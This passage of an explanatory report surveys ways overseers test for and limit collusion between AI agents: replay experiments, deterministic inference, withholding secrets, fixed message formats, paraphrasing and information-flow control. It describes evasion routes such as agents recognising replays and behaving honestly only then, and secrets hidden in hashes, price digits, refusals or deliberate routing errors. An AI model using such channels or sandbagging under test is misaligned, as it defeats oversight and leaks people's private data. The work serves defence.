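The cheapest replay takes one logged prompt, changes it and asks the agent for its next reply. Xu made about 26,900 short calls to language models for about $6. At that price, the 620 replies needed to detect a 10-point shift would cost about 14 cents, and the 62,000 needed to detect a 1-point shift would cost about $14. Agents' prompts are often much longer than Xu's, and newer models can cost more, but many overseers will be able to afford this kind of test.

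If the same two tests required repeating whole runs at $10 each, they would cost $6,200 and $620,000. An overseer cannot always replay single prompts instead, because a signal that one agent receives on Monday may affect a contract it signs on Friday, and testing that link means repeating everything in between. Chance differences also accumulate. Once two runs have taken different first steps, the agents see different results and make different choices, so later differences are hard to trace to the original change.

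Many actions, such as paying a supplier or emailing a customer, cannot be repeated as an experiment. The overseer can instead change the agent's input, feed it the logged results up to that point, and intercept its next action before it takes effect. This works for only one step. If the changed input leads the agent to ask the customer a different question, the log contains no answer, and the overseer has to simulate one. The simulated answer may differ from what the real customer would have said, so the simulation may have caused any difference between runs.

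### Fixing the random seed

Replay can require far fewer runs if both conditions use the same random draws. Suppose the agent raises its price whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its probability of raising. If that probability is 50% in one condition and 60% in the other, and both use the same number, the two runs differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens in one pair out of ten. If the secret had no effect, no pair would differ. The overseer would have an 80% chance of seeing a difference within 16 pairs, or 32 runs, instead of 620. For a shift of 1 percentage point, 161 pairs would give the same chance.

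Savings are smaller in practice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave different language models the same random draws and needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare the models' scores. Their proofs cover single-token answers, when there are only two possible answers or the two models are sufficiently similar. In a long reply, one changed word alters everything after it, and the shared draws then apply to different sentences. An honest agent's probabilities may also shift slightly when any part of its prompt changes, so a single mismatched pair is not proof of collusion.

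Setting a seed, the number that determines the random draws, does not guarantee identical runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only how the model samples its words. The probabilities themselves can change because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. According to *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a graphics processor adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch. It rounds after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. That may change one word, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

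Serving software can prevent identical prompts from producing different outputs, but it then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests with 50 trials each. In normal operation, identical prompts produced three or four different outputs in the simplest test and up to 18 in a harder one. With a fixed order of addition, every test produced one output, but the software ran about 34% slower on average. Zhao and colleagues found that this approach cut the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. Their alternative processes each new prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size. In one comparison, a step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order of addition and 32.6 with padding.

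An overseer needs this precision only for the replays, so the slowdown need not affect ordinary users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that makes selected requests repeatable and slows down only those. But an overseer can reproduce the original run exactly only if the developer served it in a repeatable mode and kept the seed. Zhao and colleagues do not promise identical results on different hardware or software versions, so an archived run may stop being reproducible after an upgrade.

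The numerical noise matters most for choices that already take many runs to test. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the noise was negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Reading a model's word probabilities directly is cheaper than estimating them from many replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether a company has changed the model behind its online service. The method sends the letter "x", records the probabilities of the most likely first words of the reply, and averages over ten requests because the probabilities fluctuate. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that read the model's text. The method also detected smaller changes than those two did.

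An overseer could test a one-word decision the same way, by checking whether the probability of "raise" changes with the secret. This test is less useful if the agent reasons in writing first, because the probability of the final word then depends on the reasoning it happened to write. The overseer also needs a provider that reveals the probabilities. Only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large marketplace revealed them.

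### Agents that recognise a replay

All these estimates assume that an agent acts in a replay as it would in real use. Suppose its behaviour in real use shifts by 10 points, but it recognises 90% of replays and behaves honestly in those. The average shift in the replays is then only 1 point, so the overseer needs 31,000 runs per condition instead of 310. If the agent recognises every replay and behaves honestly in all of them, no number of runs will reveal the shift.

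A replayed prompt gives an agent few clues that it is in a replay, because the prompt is identical to a real one except for the change being tested. Repeating a long run gives it many more, such as a simulated customer who writes oddly or a website that no longer exists. An agent that can check a live clock may notice that the message it has just received is a week old. Short replays that are intercepted before the agent can look anything up are therefore harder to recognise, and they also cost less to run.

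Signed messages are less of an obstacle when the overseer changes the secret and re-runs the sender, because the sender then writes and signs the new message itself.

Schroeder de Witt expects more capable models to help colluders more than overseers. Better monitors interpret messages and probe systems more effectively, but agents can respond with obfuscation and authentication, and they also get better at finding ways to coordinate. Nobody has measured which side gains more. If this expectation is right, today's replay results will become less reliable as agents improve.

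### Withholding the secret

An agent cannot leak a secret it has never seen. In the routing task, for example, a program could delete the administrative details before the sender reads the record. This would remove the private bit without affecting routing, which doesn't use those details.

Telling an agent to keep a secret is much weaker. The honest sender in that task sometimes ignored its instruction to withhold those details. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) distinguishes warnings in a prompt from controls that remove the protected text. A warning leaves the text visible, so secrecy depends on how the model behaves. If a control removes the only copy, the model can reveal the exact text only by guessing it.

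Withholding a secret from an agent is the best option when the secret is unrelated to the task, but often it is relevant. For example, an agent that negotiates a price needs to know its own company's costs. An overseer who hides them will make the negotiation safer but get a worse deal.

### A fixed message format

If the sender must see the secret, the overseer can still limit what the sender can tell the receiver. Pandey and colleagues did this by reducing every routing message to a standard form. A simple program between the agents passes on the standard message for the route it finds, or "REJECT" if it finds none, so the receiver can get only 17 different messages.

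With the format in place, the public rule for reading the private bit from the selecting sender's messages was right only 49.95% of the time. No other rule could have been right more than 51.4% of the time, because this sender named a wrong route in only 1.4% of messages. The same error rate limits the leak to 0.028 bits.

The receiver made the same routing decision with and without the format in all 57,344 comparisons, so the format did not reduce routing accuracy. By contrast, testing a single sender by replay would take 620 runs to detect a 10-point effect, and the result would apply only to the behaviour tested.

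The restriction did so little harm here because the receiver was a program that used only the route. The format discarded the sender's short summary of each incident, which a human technician or a second language model might have needed. Pandey and colleagues exclude receivers that need free text, which rules out tasks such as drafting a contract together. In an intermediate case, two purchasing agents might exchange a product code, a quantity and a price in fixed fields, but a price quoted to the penny could carry a signal in its last digits. Rounding prices to the nearest £10 would remove most of the room for a signal, but it would also limit the agents' ability to bargain.

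The overseer also has to keep measuring how often the sender names a wrong route, because the limit depends on that rate. This requires a sample of incidents with trusted correct answers, which is usually easier to get than a trusted record of every secret.

### Paraphrasing

When agents need free text, the overseer can have another model reword each message before delivery. This destroys codes that depend on exact wording. In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, for example, the receiver reads the private bit from a hash of the whole message. Changing one character produces an unrelated hash, so the receiver could only guess the bit unless the sender could predict the new wording.

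Paraphrasing does not remove signals carried by a message's meaning. Pandey and colleagues note that Motwani and colleagues use semantic entropy, the uncertainty about what a message means once differences in wording are ignored, as the upper limit on how much information can leak through an ideal paraphraser. If a seller can open with any of eight equally natural remarks about different topics, its choice can convey three bits however thoroughly another model rewords the remark. A fixed format works better because it also removes the choice of topic.

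Paraphrasing adds a model call to every message, which takes little compute compared with hundreds of replays. But it makes messages less useful when exact wording matters. A reworded contract clause may have a different legal effect, and a reworded line of code may not run. An overseer could exempt code and figures, but colluders could then hide signals in those.

### Information-flow control

An overseer can use information-flow control instead of rewriting messages. CaMeL and LLMBDA do this, allowing or blocking data according to its label. LLMBDA, by Garby and colleagues, also labels a model's conversation, so once a secret enters it, everything the model writes there counts as secret.

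This rule closes even channels nobody has thought of, including the choice of topic, but it also blocks much legitimate work. In the routing task, the sender reads the route and the private bit in the same record, so its whole message would count as secret and the receiver could not act on it. The developer must either have a model that has not seen the secret write the message or make an exception for the route. A fixed format suits such an exception because the developer can work out how much information it could leak.

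Tests show how much usefulness agents can lose, though they involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, rather than collusion. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 banking tasks with its policy checks on, about half as many as without them. They also cite results for TypeGuard, a similar system, in which the number of office tasks completed fell from 15 of 21 to eight. In LLMBDA, a program can mark untrusted data as trusted. With this option, Garby and colleagues' own agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. Attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs that faced one. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Without the option, the agent would have blocked the payment, but it would also have refused honest tasks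 of the same kind.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call, just before it happens, against what the user authorised. The paper uses each benchmark's own score to measure how well an agent based on GPT-5.6-luna did its ordinary work under several defences. FIDES is another system that labels data.

| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | FIDES | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 73.8 | 57.0 | not listed | 72.1 |
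| AgentDyn | 74.8 | 0.0 | not listed | 73.6 |
| WASP | 86.9 | not listed | 59.5 | 95.2 |

CaMeL's score of zero suggests that it was unsuited to AgentDyn, so the comparison may exaggerate how much strict labelling lowers scores. PACE's effect on scores also varied. With another model and a smaller set of AgentDyn cases, its score fell from 66.7 to 33.3.

PACE gives a weaker guarantee than LLMBDA. It looks for protected values in a fixed list of encodings, and Li and colleagues say it can miss a secret that an agent paraphrases, translates or sends in fragments. Two agents that had agreed on a code could do any of these. They could also signal through refusals. One agent could attempt a forbidden action or not, depending on the secret, and the other may be able to see whether the system blocked it. Li and colleagues leave this channel open. Garby and colleagues found a similar one in CaMeL,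 where an ordinary program restarts the agent after a blocked attempt. An attacker who controls that loop can extract a whole secret, one bit per attempt.

### When a few bits are enough

Fixed formats and paraphrasing still leak a little information, which can be harmful. Schroeder de Witt discusses a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives a program confidential data and receives a bill for the service. The program's owner gets a copy of the bill, so the program could hide some of the data in the exact amount. Lampson advised reducing the capacity of any such channel that cannot be removed.

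Schroeder de Witt argues that this advice relies on an unstated assumption that the program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of the data. That is true of an ordinary program, but two capable agents can both work out which fact matters most, such as whether a customer is about to default on a loan. They can then use the whole channel to send that fact, so one bit can do most of the damage of a full disclosure. They may not need to agree on the fact beforehand, because their shared knowledge of the world makes the choice obvious.

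A limit on leaked bits still limits harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

- the sender is not choosing strategically what to leak
- the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact
- the channel's capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact

The routing task shows when the last condition helps. Pandey and colleagues put the limit for private information of any kind at 0.163 bits per message. At that rate, stealing one megabyte of records would take at least 49 million messages, so the fixed format strongly protects against bulk theft.

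It protects a single fact less well. Suppose half of all patients have a certain diagnosis, and the sender uses all its routing errors to signal it. The sender names a wrong route in 2.8% of messages about patients with the diagnosis and in none about the others, which keeps its overall error rate at 1.4%. A receiver who knows the correct routes can guess the diagnosis from one message with 51.4% accuracy. After 100 messages about the same patient, accuracy rises to 97%.

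Rare facts are even easier to leak. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain diagnosis, revealing whether a given patient has it takes only 0.011 bits on average, well below the limit for a single message. A sender that otherwise made no errors could reveal the diagnosis by naming a wrong route for exactly those patients, and its error rate would be 0.1%.

Schroeder de Witt offers no experiment, so it is unclear how often today's agents would single out the most damaging fact. The examples above require only that the sender does so and the receiver understands. An overseer who cannot rule this out has to limit what the receiver can do with a signal as well as how much it receives. A purchasing agent that learns a rival's reserve price can do less harm if it may sign only small contracts, or if someone who has not seen the messages must approve large ones. These limits also restrict honest agents,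 and they cause delays and extra staff work for the overseer.
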